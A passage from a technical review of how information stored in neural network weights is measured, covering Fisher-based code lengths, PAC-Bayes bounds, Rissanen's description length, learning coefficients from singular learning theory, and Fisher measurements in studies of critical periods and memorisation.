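The best noise is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Substituting it back gives the information in the weights:

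KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ log det(H + (β/λ²)I) + ½k log(λ²/β) + (‖θ*‖² + tr Σ)/(2λ²) − k/2

The first two terms combine into a sum over the eigenvalues h of H, where each eigenvalue contributes ½ log(1 + λ²h/β). Researchers then usually replace H with F, an approximation with the limits described in the previous section.

Take one weight with λ = 1 and β = 0.01. With average loss, this β corresponds to 100 examples.

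| Curvature h | Best noise (standard deviation) | Logarithmic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

The standard deviation of the noise is almost exactly 1/√(Nh), the Cramér–Rao precision from the start of this section. A hundredfold increase in curvature makes the noise ten times narrower, so coding the weight takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits. The other terms subtract up to 0.7 bits and add θ²/(2λ²) nats, which grows with the size of the weight.

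The formulas of Achille and colleagues have different constants. They expand the loss as tr(HΣ), without the factor of ½, the same omission noted earlier in their expression for the KL divergence. This gives the noise covariance (β/2)(H + (β/2λ²)I)⁻¹, which is the correct formula evaluated at β/2. In the example this adds half a bit to each logarithmic part. Their final expression also has −k where their formula for the KL divergence gives −k/2. With −k, a weight of zero in a flat direction would contribute −½ nat, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. Apart from the shift in β, neither error affects which of two networks of the same size has more information at a given β, but both change the number of nats.

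A more serious difficulty is that the quadratic approximation can fail in flat directions. Achille and colleagues justify it by noting that Σ is proportional to β, so the noise is small when β is small. But where H has a zero eigenvalue, the formula gives a variance of λ², the same as P's, however small β is. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx at (1, 1), the flat direction lowers one weight while raising the other. A step of length s along it raises the loss by s⁴/8, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.375 to the expected loss, where the formula predicts no increase. The noise that minimises C has a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the direction contributes about 0.8 nats instead of zero. Large networks have many such directions, so the Gaussian formula can underestimate the total by a lot.

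Achille and colleagues also trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane, computing F directly from its definition. During training, the log-determinant of F rose as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps as the network learned new features. They take this as support for treating F as a measure of the information in the model.

The rise doesn't depend on the units of the weights, because any linear change of coordinates shifts log det F by the same constant at every step of training. This holds only while F is invertible. In a large network det F is zero, so one has to add the term (β/λ²)I to F, and the shape of the curve then depends on the units again. The experiment was also limited to a single small network on a toy problem.

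### What a short code guarantees

A short code matters because of the PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits the test loss in terms of KL(Q ‖ P). Achille and colleagues use a version by David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test loss ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) × [ training loss + (β/N)(KL(Q ‖ P) + log(1/δ)) ]

where both losses are averages over examples and over weights drawn from Q. Apart from the log(1/δ) term, the bracket is C divided by N, with β priced for the summed loss. Minimising C therefore minimises an upper bound on the test loss.

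With 60,000 examples, a training loss of 0.02, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a test loss below 0.21 if the weights contain 5,000 nats of information. At 30,000 nats the bound is 1.04. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing, and researchers call it vacuous.

The theorem assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also needs a bounded loss, so one has to clip the cross-entropy, which can otherwise be arbitrarily large. β and P must be fixed before seeing the training data, which rules out the fitted P of Hinton and van Camp unless the message length also includes the bits needed to describe P. The guarantee covers networks drawn at random from Q, so it is informative about the trained network itself only if the noise makes little difference.

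P must also be a proper probability distribution. Letting λ go to infinity to avoid favouring any weights makes the term k log λ infinite and the bound useless.

### Shannon information and Fisher information

The definition gives Shannon's mutual information for a particular choice of P. Suppose datasets D come from some known distribution and training turns each one into a distribution Q over weights. Let Q̄ be the average of these distributions over all datasets. Then

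average of KL(Q ‖ P) over datasets = I(θ; D) + KL(Q̄ ‖ P)

where I(θ; D) is the mutual information between the weights and the dataset, the average amount that seeing the weights tells us about which dataset produced them. The last term is never negative and vanishes when P = Q̄. So Q̄ is the best code on average, its cost is the Shannon information, and any other P gives an upper bound.

This choice is ideal for the PAC-Bayes bound averaged over datasets, but nobody can compute it for a real network because that would require training on every dataset that might have occurred. The Gaussian formula gives a looser bound but needs only one training run, which is why Fisher information is attractive.

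Achille and colleagues measured how loose it can be in a toy problem. Each dataset contained 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model had to estimate the mean, and its output was a fixed function of its weight. Several values of the weight gave the same output, but the function was steeper at some of them than at others. With smaller batches, SGD more often ended at weights where the Fisher information was low, and both the Fisher information and the Shannon information fell.

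The Shannon information was about 4 nats, enough to tell about 55 cases apart. The Gaussian code took between 4,000 and 5,000 nats with the Gaussian P that gave the lowest average. This figure is hard to reconcile with the formula above, because Achille and colleagues describe the example as one-dimensional. For a single weight, a logarithmic part of 4,500 nats would require λ²h/β to be about e⁹⁰⁰⁰. The inequality guarantees that the Gaussian code is at least as long as the Shannon information, but the reported size of the gap is questionable.

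They also derive a closer connection, which uses F to measure how much the final weights move when the dataset changes. Let w(D) be the weights that training reaches from dataset D, and ∇w its derivative with respect to the dataset. Up to terms that don't depend on the network, the Shannon information between the weights and the dataset is approximately half the average log-determinant of (∇w)ᵀF(∇w). This matrix uses Fisher length to measure the changes in the weights, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for them. A network stores little about its dataset if replacing a few examples hardly changes its predictions, however sharp its minimum is in Euclidean distance.

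The derivation assumes that datasets vary smoothly, that the weights nearly determine which dataset produced them, that Q is normal with covariance βF⁻¹, and that F barely changes with the data. The last two assumptions are doubtful for large networks, where F has no inverse. As an illustration, Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell zeros from ones, then replaced one training image and retrained from the same starting point with the same random seed. The two runs ended close together relative to the curvature of the loss, which suggests that the network did not memorise that image.

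### Information in the activations

The same authors also connect the information in the weights to invariance to nuisances, which is separate from invariance to a change of coordinates. A nuisance is something that affects the input but is unrelated to the label, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat. A representation, meaning the activations in some layer, is invariant to a nuisance if it carries no information about that nuisance.

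Achille and Soatto proved that if a representation z keeps everything the input x says about the label y, then the information it has about any nuisance n is limited:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

Suppose ten classes are equally likely and the image determines the class, so I(x; y) is 2.3 nats. If the activations hold 5 nats about the image, they hold at most 2.7 about the lighting. A representation that retains less information beyond what the task needs can hold less about nuisances such as lighting.

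The remaining step is to relate information in the weights to information in the activations. An ordinary network is a deterministic function, so the mutual information between its input and its activations is typically infinite or uninformative. Achille and colleagues therefore add the noise Q to the weights and define the effective information as how much the resulting noisy activations reveal about the input. Weights with low Fisher information tolerate more noise, so the activations are noisier and contain less information about the input. They derive this for small β by treating the activations as linear in the noise.

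Achille and Soatto give an explicit bound for a single linear layer, assuming multiplicative noise on the weights, roughly normal outputs and uncorrelated inputs. For several layers they give only an upper limit, set by the tightest layer, and they note that this limit can be loose. They also trained classifiers on digits partly hidden by random clutter. Lowering the information in the weights lowered the estimated information about the clutter in the activations, while the information about the digit stayed the same. The estimate relied on a second network trained to detect the clutter, and its accuracy is not guaranteed.

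These results show that networks under pressure to keep little information in their weights tend to discard irrelevant detail, but they don't show this for ordinary trained networks. The activations of an ordinary network may still contain the detail in a form that small changes in the weights would scramble.

### What happens in other coordinates

KL(Q ‖ P) is invariant under reparameterisation as long as both distributions move to the new coordinates. The density of each one is divided by the same factor |det J|, which cancels in the ratio Q/P. In the Gaussian case with a linear change of coordinates one can see this directly. For a P with any covariance Λ, the logarithmic part is

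½ log det(I + ΛH/β)

This has the same value in the new coordinates at a minimum of the loss, because βΛ⁻¹ acts as the metric G in the earlier discussion of G⁻¹H. The code sets a unit of length, which the determinant of H alone does not.

The invariance is lost if someone writes down a fresh P = N(0, λ²I) in each coordinate system, as a researcher who started in those coordinates naturally would. Moving to a rescaled copy of the network under a fixed P has the same effect. For the two-weight network with λ = 1 and β = 0.01, the Gaussian formula gives these costs in nats:

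| Part of the cost | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic part | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Size of the weights, ‖θ*‖²/(2λ²) | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Remaining terms | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.2 | 54.1 |

The two networks compute the same function, but the second costs 51 nats more. The sharper minimum adds only 1.95 of these, through the log-determinant, and the larger weights add 49. The cost is also 54.1 nats if we keep the weights at (1, 1), relabel them as a′ = 10a and b′ = b/10, and reset P to the standard normal in the new labels. If we instead transform P along with the labels, the cost stays at 3.2 nats.

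A comparison between two networks can depend almost entirely on P, and the data do not determine P. Widening P from λ = 1 to λ = 10 raises the coding length at (1, 1) from 3.2 to 4.5 nats and lowers it at (10, 0.1) from 54.1 to 6.9. Achille and colleagues compare the choice of P to choosing a unit for measuring information, but changing a unit multiplies every measurement by the same number.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make its PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily bad without changing the function it computes. With one hidden unit and a fixed Gaussian P, multiplying the incoming weight by a large number, dividing the outgoing weight by it and rescaling Q to match makes KL(Q ‖ P) grow with the square of that number.

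Their remedy is to search all the rescaled versions of Q for the one with the shortest code under the same P. Rescaling doesn't change Q's training or test loss, so the resulting bound holds for the original network. For normal distributions P centred on zero, they proved that the search has a single best answer and gave an algorithm that finds it. They tested it on digit classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL term typically shrank to about a quarter of its size and the bound to about half, which turned some vacuous bounds into useful ones.

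Achille and Soatto avoided part of the problem by using noise that multiplies each weight and a P whose density is proportional to 1/|θ|, which treats all scales alike. To first order, a weight θ with curvature h then costs ½ log(θ²h/β) plus a constant. Rescaling multiplies θ² and divides h by the same number, so the cost doesn't change, and both versions of the two-weight network come to 4.6 nats plus the constant. But this P does not integrate to a finite total, so the constant is arbitrary and the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous, as they acknowledge. The cost is also computed one weight at a time, so using coordinates that mix several weights would change it.

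They used this code to derive a bound implying that flat minima with small weights have low information. A network can also have low information at a sharp minimum, so they conclude that their theory doesn't conflict with the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues.

### The confidence problem

Fisher information can also fall when a network has forgotten nothing. With respect to a single logit it is p(1 − p), as in the first worked example, so it shrinks towards zero as further training makes a correct prediction more certain. If F measured stored information, the network would have lost most of its information about the example as its prediction became more certain.

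F measures sensitivity to small changes, which is low for confident predictions, but forgetting is a large change. If new training returns each prediction to 50%, the Fisher estimate of the effect is half of F times the squared change in the logit.

| Prediction before forgetting | F for the logit | Fisher estimate of the change (nats) | Exact KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
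| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Losing the more confident prediction changes the output more, but the Fisher estimate puts the two in the opposite order.

The full code length does not always fall as confidence rises either, because a higher logit is also a larger number to encode. If the logit is a single weight with curvature F and β = 0.01, raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the code length from 3.1 to 10.7 nats when the prior standard deviation λ is 1, but reduces it from 2.9 to 1.9 nats when λ is 10. Whether the network seems to gain or lose information therefore depends on the prior P.

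The problem affects elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for keeping a network from forgetting old tasks. EWC gives each weight an importance score, usually its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix after the old task, and penalises changes to important weights during the new one. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that examples the network classifies correctly and confidently add almost nothing to these scores, and that most examples are of this kind by the end of training. They compute the scores from the training labels, which strictly gives the empirical Fisher, where the effect is stronger.

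They fix this by reversing the sign of the logits when calculating the scores, so that a confident correct prediction produces a large gradient. In one test they trained networks on 50 classes from a subset of ImageNet and then on five more groups of ten classes, without keeping any old images. At the end, the network trained with ordinary EWC classified 11.4% of test images correctly, and the one with reversed logits classified 66.2% correctly. A related method that scores weights by how much they affect the size of the logits, without softmax, reached 21.1%.

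The success of the reversed scores suggests that the Fisher scores missed weights the old classes depended on. It doesn't make the reversed scores a better measure of information, because they estimate neither the Fisher matrix nor a code length. If every Fisher score were too small by the same factor, a stronger penalty would make up for it. But the contributions shrink most for the examples the network classifies most confidently, so the few it classifies with low confidence dominate the scores.

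## Description lengths that do not depend on the coordinates

The coding length of a network's weights depends on the distribution P, and researchers using different coordinates may each choose a different P. For models with few parameters, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen removed this dependence by building the code from the Fisher matrix F. His formula requires F to be invertible, so it fails for neural networks. Singular learning theory offers a replacement that keeps part of the invariance to coordinates.

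### Rissanen's code length

Suppose a model has k parameters and the data consist of n independent observations. Rissanen (1996), in *Fisher information and stochastic complexity*, derived the code length

length ≈ −log p(data | θ̂) + (k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det F) dθ

where θ̂ is the parameter setting that fits the data best and F is the Fisher matrix for one observation. The main condition is that the parameter estimates follow the central limit theorem.

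The misfit, −log p(data | θ̂), is the number of nats needed to send the data if the receiver already knew θ̂. The other two terms are the extra nats needed because the receiver doesn't. Errors in the estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with a hundred times as many observations, each parameter needs one more decimal digit, or 2.3 nats. This growth is the (k/2) log n term. The integral measures the size of the parameter space in units of the precision that the data allow. It replaces the range R that someone had to choose in the simpler estimate log(R√(NF)).

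The misfit depends only on the predicted probabilities, and k and n are counts, so reparameterisation does not change them. The volume element √(det F) dθ has the same value in every coordinate system, so its integral over the whole model does too. The total description length is therefore invariant.

For a coin, the integral is the Fisher length of the full range, which is π whether we use the probability or the logit. With 100 tosses, describing the parameter takes ½ log(100/2π) + log π = 1.38 + 1.14 ≈ 2.53 nats, or 3.65 bits. If 90 tosses land heads, the misfit adds 32.5 nats, for a total of 35.0 nats. Sending each toss as one bit would take 69.3 nats.

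Rissanen obtained the same length without integrating over parameters. His code starts from the probability p of each sequence of tosses under the coin that fits it best. For 100 tosses, these probabilities add up to 13.2 over all possible sequences. The probabilities behind a code can't add up to more than 1, so no code can give every sequence the length −log p. Dividing each probability by 13.2 gives a valid code and adds log 13.2 = 2.58 nats to every message. The 2.53 nats from the formula approximate this number.

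Averaging the likelihood over the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to √(det F), also gives Rissanen's length in large samples, so it can serve as a P that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Many other priors share this property, since the square root of the determinant of any metric transforms in the same way. Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions*, therefore looked for another reason to choose F. When n observations come from one of two models, the chance of mistaking one for the other falls roughly as exp(−n × KL), so models whose KL divergence is below some multiple of 1/n are practically indistinguishable. The models indistinguishable from a given one fill an ellipsoid around it, with volume proportional to 1/√(det F). Giving each ellipsoid the same weight yields the Jeffreys prior, which treats all distinguishable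 distributions, rather than all parameter values, as equally likely.

The parameters' contribution to the description length is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models. For the coin, that number is e^2.53, or 12.5. The Fisher length for 100 tosses is 31.4 standard errors, so each distinguishable model covers about 2.5 standard errors.

### Networks with a singular Fisher matrix

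In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the determinant of F is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for all weights. The integral in Rissanen's formula is therefore zero, and the formula gives a length of minus infinity.

The parameter count is also wrong, because only the product c = ab affects the predictions, so the network has one effective parameter. In terms of c, the Fisher information is 1. If c lies between −1 and 1, the integral is 2 and the parameter term for 100 observations is 1.38 + 0.69 ≈ 2.08 nats. There is no obvious way to rewrite a large network like this. For a million weights and 60,000 examples, (k/2) log(n/2π) is 4.6 million nats, many times the number needed to send the labels directly when there are ten classes.

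*A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Ke Sun and Frank Nielsen, 2019) defines the local dimensionality of a network as the rank of F at its weights, which is the number of independent directions in which a small step changes the predictions to first order. This number is 1 on the curve ab = 1, and in a large network it varies with the weights.

An earlier version of the paper, *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, also treats a direction as singular if its eigenvalue is below a small threshold, but the number of directions counted this way depends on the units of the weights.

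The earlier version turns the idea into a code length. Its prior multiplies a normal density of width s by √(det(F + ε₁I)), where ε₁ is a small positive number that keeps the determinant above zero. If F is roughly constant over the relevant region, the terms combine into

length ≈ misfit + Σ ½ log(1 + s²nf), summed over the eigenvalues f of F

This sum is the logarithmic part of the Gaussian code for the weights, with β = 1/n. A direction with f = 0 adds nothing to it, and one with a large f adds about ½ log n plus a constant.

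Sun and Nielsen describe the effect of small eigenvalues as "negative complexity" and argue that a network can become simpler as it gains parameters. Small eigenvalues offset most of the (k/2) log n, but the sum above cannot be negative. Their estimate that the complexity eventually falls without limit comes from expanding the logarithm to second order around the mean eigenvalue. That expansion fails when most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are large, as in real networks. They illustrate the formula only with hand-picked constants, and they acknowledge that their prior isn't invariant under reparameterisation.

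### The learning coefficient

The rank of F can also be too low. Suppose the true product in the two-weight network is 0. At a = b = 0, F vanishes and its rank is 0, so a code based on the rank would give the weights a description length that does not grow with n. But increasing both weights to 0.5 changes the output coefficient from 0 to 0.25, which enough data can detect.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. It starts from a volume instead of from F. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is less than ε above its lowest value. If F has an inverse, this region is nearly an ellipsoid for small ε, and each of its k axes is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) shrinks as ε^(k/2). Watanabe showed that in singular models

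V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where the learning coefficient λ is a rational number and the multiplicity m is a whole number. (From here on, λ is not the width of P.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the definition to a single minimum by restricting the volume to a ball around it. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

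The table gives the share of the square with a and b between −2 and 2 where the loss is within ε of its minimum.

| Tolerance ε | Two separate weights, loss ½(a² + b²) | f = abx, true product 1 | f = abx, true product 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.20% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0020% | 0.35% | 1.75% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.000020% | 0.035% | 0.23% |

The tolerance falls a hundredfold from each row to the next. For two separate weights, this divides the share by 100, so λ is 1, which is k/2. For a true product of 1, it divides the share by 10, so λ is ½. For a true product of 0, it divides the share by 6.7 and then by 7.5, and the factor slowly approaches 10. λ is again ½, but m is 2, which adds a logarithm that slows the shrinkage.

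When the loss is a product of even powers of the weights, λ is 1 divided by the largest power, and m is the number of weights raised to that power. The loss a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2, and the loss a²b⁴ has λ = ¼ and m = 1.

Miki Aoyagi found an exact formula for λ in linear networks with any number of layers. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights, so k/2 is 10,000. If the true map from inputs to outputs has rank 10, the formula gives λ = 3,987.5. At the most singular minima, where both weight matrices also have rank 10, F has rank 1,900, half of which is 950. λ is therefore about 40% of the estimate from the number of weights and about four times the estimate from the rank of F.

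Exact learning coefficients are rarely known for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that general formulas are largely missing even for three-layer networks, and derives an upper bound instead. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for computing the coefficients exactly in models with two parameters.

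### What a change of coordinates does to λ

Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. Such a change multiplies each small piece of volume by |det J|, which stays between two positive constants near the minimum. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so it shrinks at the same rate, although the constant c can change.

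The same argument covers rescaling between layers. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 maps the neighbourhood of (1, 1) smoothly onto the neighbourhood of (10, 0.1) without changing the loss, so λ is ½ at both points. The trace of G⁻¹H, by contrast, differs between the two points when the metric G is ordinary length.

This invariance is weaker than that of Rissanen's formula, whose constant term is also invariant. The volume V(ε) at any fixed tolerance still depends on the coordinates. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates such a volume instead of λ because estimating the volume takes fewer samples, but the result depends on the measure chosen for the weights.

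The learning coefficient λ also does not measure most of what people mean by sharpness. If a model's F is invertible, λ is k/2 at every minimum, flat or sharp, and the curvature affects only the constant c.

The result also requires the inverse of the coordinate change to be smooth. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight w that mixes two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

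When f₁ is the true function, w is 1 and λ is ½. When f₂ is the true function, w is 0, the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If the parameter were u = w⁸ instead, λ would be ½ in both cases. The map from w to u is smooth, but its inverse has an infinite slope at zero. The learning coefficient therefore measures how complex a function is for a particular network design. Lau and colleagues stress that f₂ could be a random lookup table and f₁ something as simple as the identity, and f₂ would still have the smaller λ.

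### A code length for singular models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, put λ into a code length. They proved that a two-part code exists whose expected excess over the ideal code, the one based on the true distribution of the data, grows as

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n increases. If F has an inverse, λ is k/2 and m is 1, and the growth matches Rissanen's. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that the network can represent the true distribution, and that no outcome's probability comes arbitrarily close to zero.

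Rissanen's code uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives each distinguishable distribution the same probability. The code of Urdshals and colleagues instead gives shorter descriptions to distributions that occupy more of the weight space, because the weights that produce them need less precision. They measure that space in the original weight coordinates, so the bounded term depends on the coordinates even though the growth in n does not. The bounded term matters when n is small. In the two-weight network with a true product of 0 and 100 observations, ½ log n is 2.3 nats and log log n is 1.5, and the unknown constant could easily be as large as either.

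A more complex solution can give a shorter message once there is enough data. Suppose one solution has a λ that is larger by 10 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per example. The larger λ adds 10 log n nats to the message and the lower loss removes 0.001n, so this solution gives the shorter message only beyond about 117,000 examples.

### Estimating λ in trained networks

Measuring how a volume shrinks in millions of dimensions is impractical, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They draw weights θ near the trained weights θ*, with probability proportional to

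exp(−τL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

where L is the average training loss, τ is n/log n, and γ keeps the samples close to θ*. The estimate is τ times the average rise in loss over these samples. If γ is negligible, a direction with curvature h gives a variance of 1/(τh) and an average rise of 1/(2τ), so it contributes ½ however steep it is. A direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power contributes ¼. These are the exponents that the volume would give.

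Lau and colleagues draw the samples by taking gradient steps on small batches with added noise, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. They tested the method on randomly generated linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values. The estimates also matched when the minimum was found by training instead of chosen by the experimenters.

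For an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, there is no exact value of λ to compare the estimates with. Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one at a time and using five random seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs.

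### Learning coefficients and compression

If λ measures how precisely the weights must be specified, networks with a larger λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia family of open language models, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and copies saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. This tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by 1.65.

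Within each model, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ. The straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, though Urdshals and colleagues left some of the training copies out of them. The close fit could partly reflect that both quantities rise during training, since plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves.

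The theory also predicts that the logarithm of the number of grid values rises linearly with λ, whereas the fitted lines are linear in the number itself. Rounding keeps the loss within ε if a grid cell fits inside the region of volume V(ε), which requires about (λ/k) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of grid values. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

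The predicted sizes are far too small. Urdshals and colleagues' estimates of λ are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. For 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance ε of 0.5, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while even rounding each weight to one of two values takes one bit per weight. The formula applies to vanishingly small ε, so 0.5 is too large, but Urdshals and colleagues also call their estimates unrealistic for large networks.

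Their sampling settings explain part of this. They found the theoretical value of τ unworkable for these models and used τ = 30 and γ = 300. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h then contributes ½ × 30h/(30h + 300) instead of ½. This is ¼ for a curvature of 10 and about 0.05 for a curvature of 1, so the estimate mostly counts directions of high curvature. With these settings, the estimate depends on the units of the weights, although the true λ is invariant. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only copies of the same model, using the same settings.

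Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with a larger estimated λ generally had to keep more of their parameters, but for the largest model the relationship flattened out late in training. Removing attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between tokens) gave curves too irregular to compare with λ. Models with a larger λ mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to the size of each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size on every weight, probably because the weights change in size during training.

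## What Fisher measurements show about learning and memorisation

The learning coefficient is hard to estimate in large networks, and the Gaussian code length depends on the choice of P. Many experimenters have instead measured stored information directly from F. Some interpret a rise in its trace during training as learning and a fall as forgetting. Others compare its eigenvectors with what the network has memorised. The trace and the eigenvectors both change under reparameterisation, and both also depend on the network's confidence and the size of its weights.

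### Critical learning periods

Covering one eye of a young kitten can damage its sight permanently, but doing the same to an adult cat has little effect. Biologists call the period of vulnerability a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again, then switched to sharp images for 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the extra training didn't repair the damage, and the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm at around epoch 30 and almost none late in training. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the class labels did no lasting harm.

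They then estimated the trace of F from labels sampled from the model, mostly in ResNets (networks whose layers have shortcut connections). The trace rose steeply at first and fell once test accuracy levelled off, although accuracy kept improving slightly. The harm done by blurring the images at each stage of training followed the same curve. They think the network first stores information about the data, then discards what it doesn't need and loses the ability to reorganise as a result. A network trained on blurred images kept a higher trace even after the blur ended. They attribute this to the network having memorised the labels one by one.

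The lasting harm doesn't depend on one training recipe, since it also appeared with a fixed learning rate, with Adam, without weight decay, and in a fully connected network trained on digits. But these checks concern accuracy, and the trace may fall only because the network grows more confident, which can shrink F even when the network forgets nothing. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports that with cross-entropy loss the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also often drops late in training, as accuracy approaches 100%. The blur study contains one piece of evidence against this explanation. Gradients computed from the training labels showed no clear trend, although growing confidence should shrink them even faster than F. Measuring the trace at a fixed level of confidence would show whether confidence explains the fall.

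Rescaling the weights would change the trace too. These networks use batch normalisation, so halving a filter's weights leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the filter's contribution to the trace. Weights change size throughout training, and some of the trace's rise and fall may be due to those changes alone.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) later reproduced critical periods without reference to F in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. They summed the outputs of two separate chains of linear layers and froze one chain for part of the training. When they froze it for the first 150 epochs, the other chain learned every feature. Freezing it from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference.

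This happens because the chains compete to reduce the same error. In a chain of two weights, the product of the weights grows at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares, so a chain with both weights at 0.5 learns 25 times as fast as one with both at 0.1. Once the faster chain has made the output correct, no error remains to train the slower one. The effect grows with depth. Linear networks trained on squared error have neither softmax confidence nor batch normalisation, so early deficits can do lasting harm without them. These results don't establish that the same kind of competition also explains the damage from blur.

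### The early Fisher explosion

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) report in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* that a large Fisher trace early in training often precedes poor test accuracy. They trained ResNets on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several learning rates, and lower learning rates gave a larger early trace and worse final accuracy. They recorded the trace when the training loss first crossed a fixed level, between epochs 2 and 7, so all the runs on a dataset had fitted the data about equally well. This limits how much of the difference in trace could be due to differences in the models' confidence.

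To test whether the trace matters in itself, they trained with a loss that also penalised the squared length of the batch's average gradient, computed with labels drawn from the model. They used learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one, where test accuracy suffers most. The last column of the table shows results for a similar penalty with labels drawn uniformly at random.

| Network and data | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small, with Fisher penalty | Small, with random-label penalty |
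|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% | 48.3% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% | 79.8% |

The penalty more than made up for the small learning rate, so the learning rate can't be the whole cause. The penalty worked best when applied from early in training and much less well when switched on late. Computing it with random labels worked almost as well as using the model's own. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that a network's predictions are close to random early in training, so the two penalties are then nearly the same. The result would also be expected if any restraint on large gradients helps, whether or not it involves information.

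Their explanation is that the penalty slows memorisation. They replaced a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones and found that the mislabelled images had longer gradients, so penalising gradient length slowed the learning of those images most. At the same accuracy on correctly labelled images, a VGG-11 trained with the penalty had memorised fewer of the wrong labels than one trained without it, and its test accuracy was 60.2% rather than 41.7%. Mixup, a standard remedy that trains on blends of two images, reached 52.3%. On a ResNet, mixup reached 61.6% and the penalty 58.3%.

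Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, confirmed part of this for batch size. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120 images, tuning the learning rate separately for every method. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 71.0% with small batches and 66.5% with large ones. Penalising the Fisher trace, estimated on groups of 128 images within each large batch, raised large-batch accuracy to 71.2%. The same penalty closed the gap on two other datasets and closed most of it on CIFAR-10. Penalising the gradients of the logits without taking the predicted probabilities into account recovered none of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100.

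The recovery failed with groups of 2,560 images, where CIFAR-100 accuracy was 65.4%. This is surprising if only the trace matters. The score averages to zero over the model's own labels, so the expected squared length of a group's average gradient is the trace divided by the group size, and a stronger penalty can make up for the division. The remaining explanation is noise, since a batch then contains only two groups instead of 40, and the penalty may have controlled the trace poorly.

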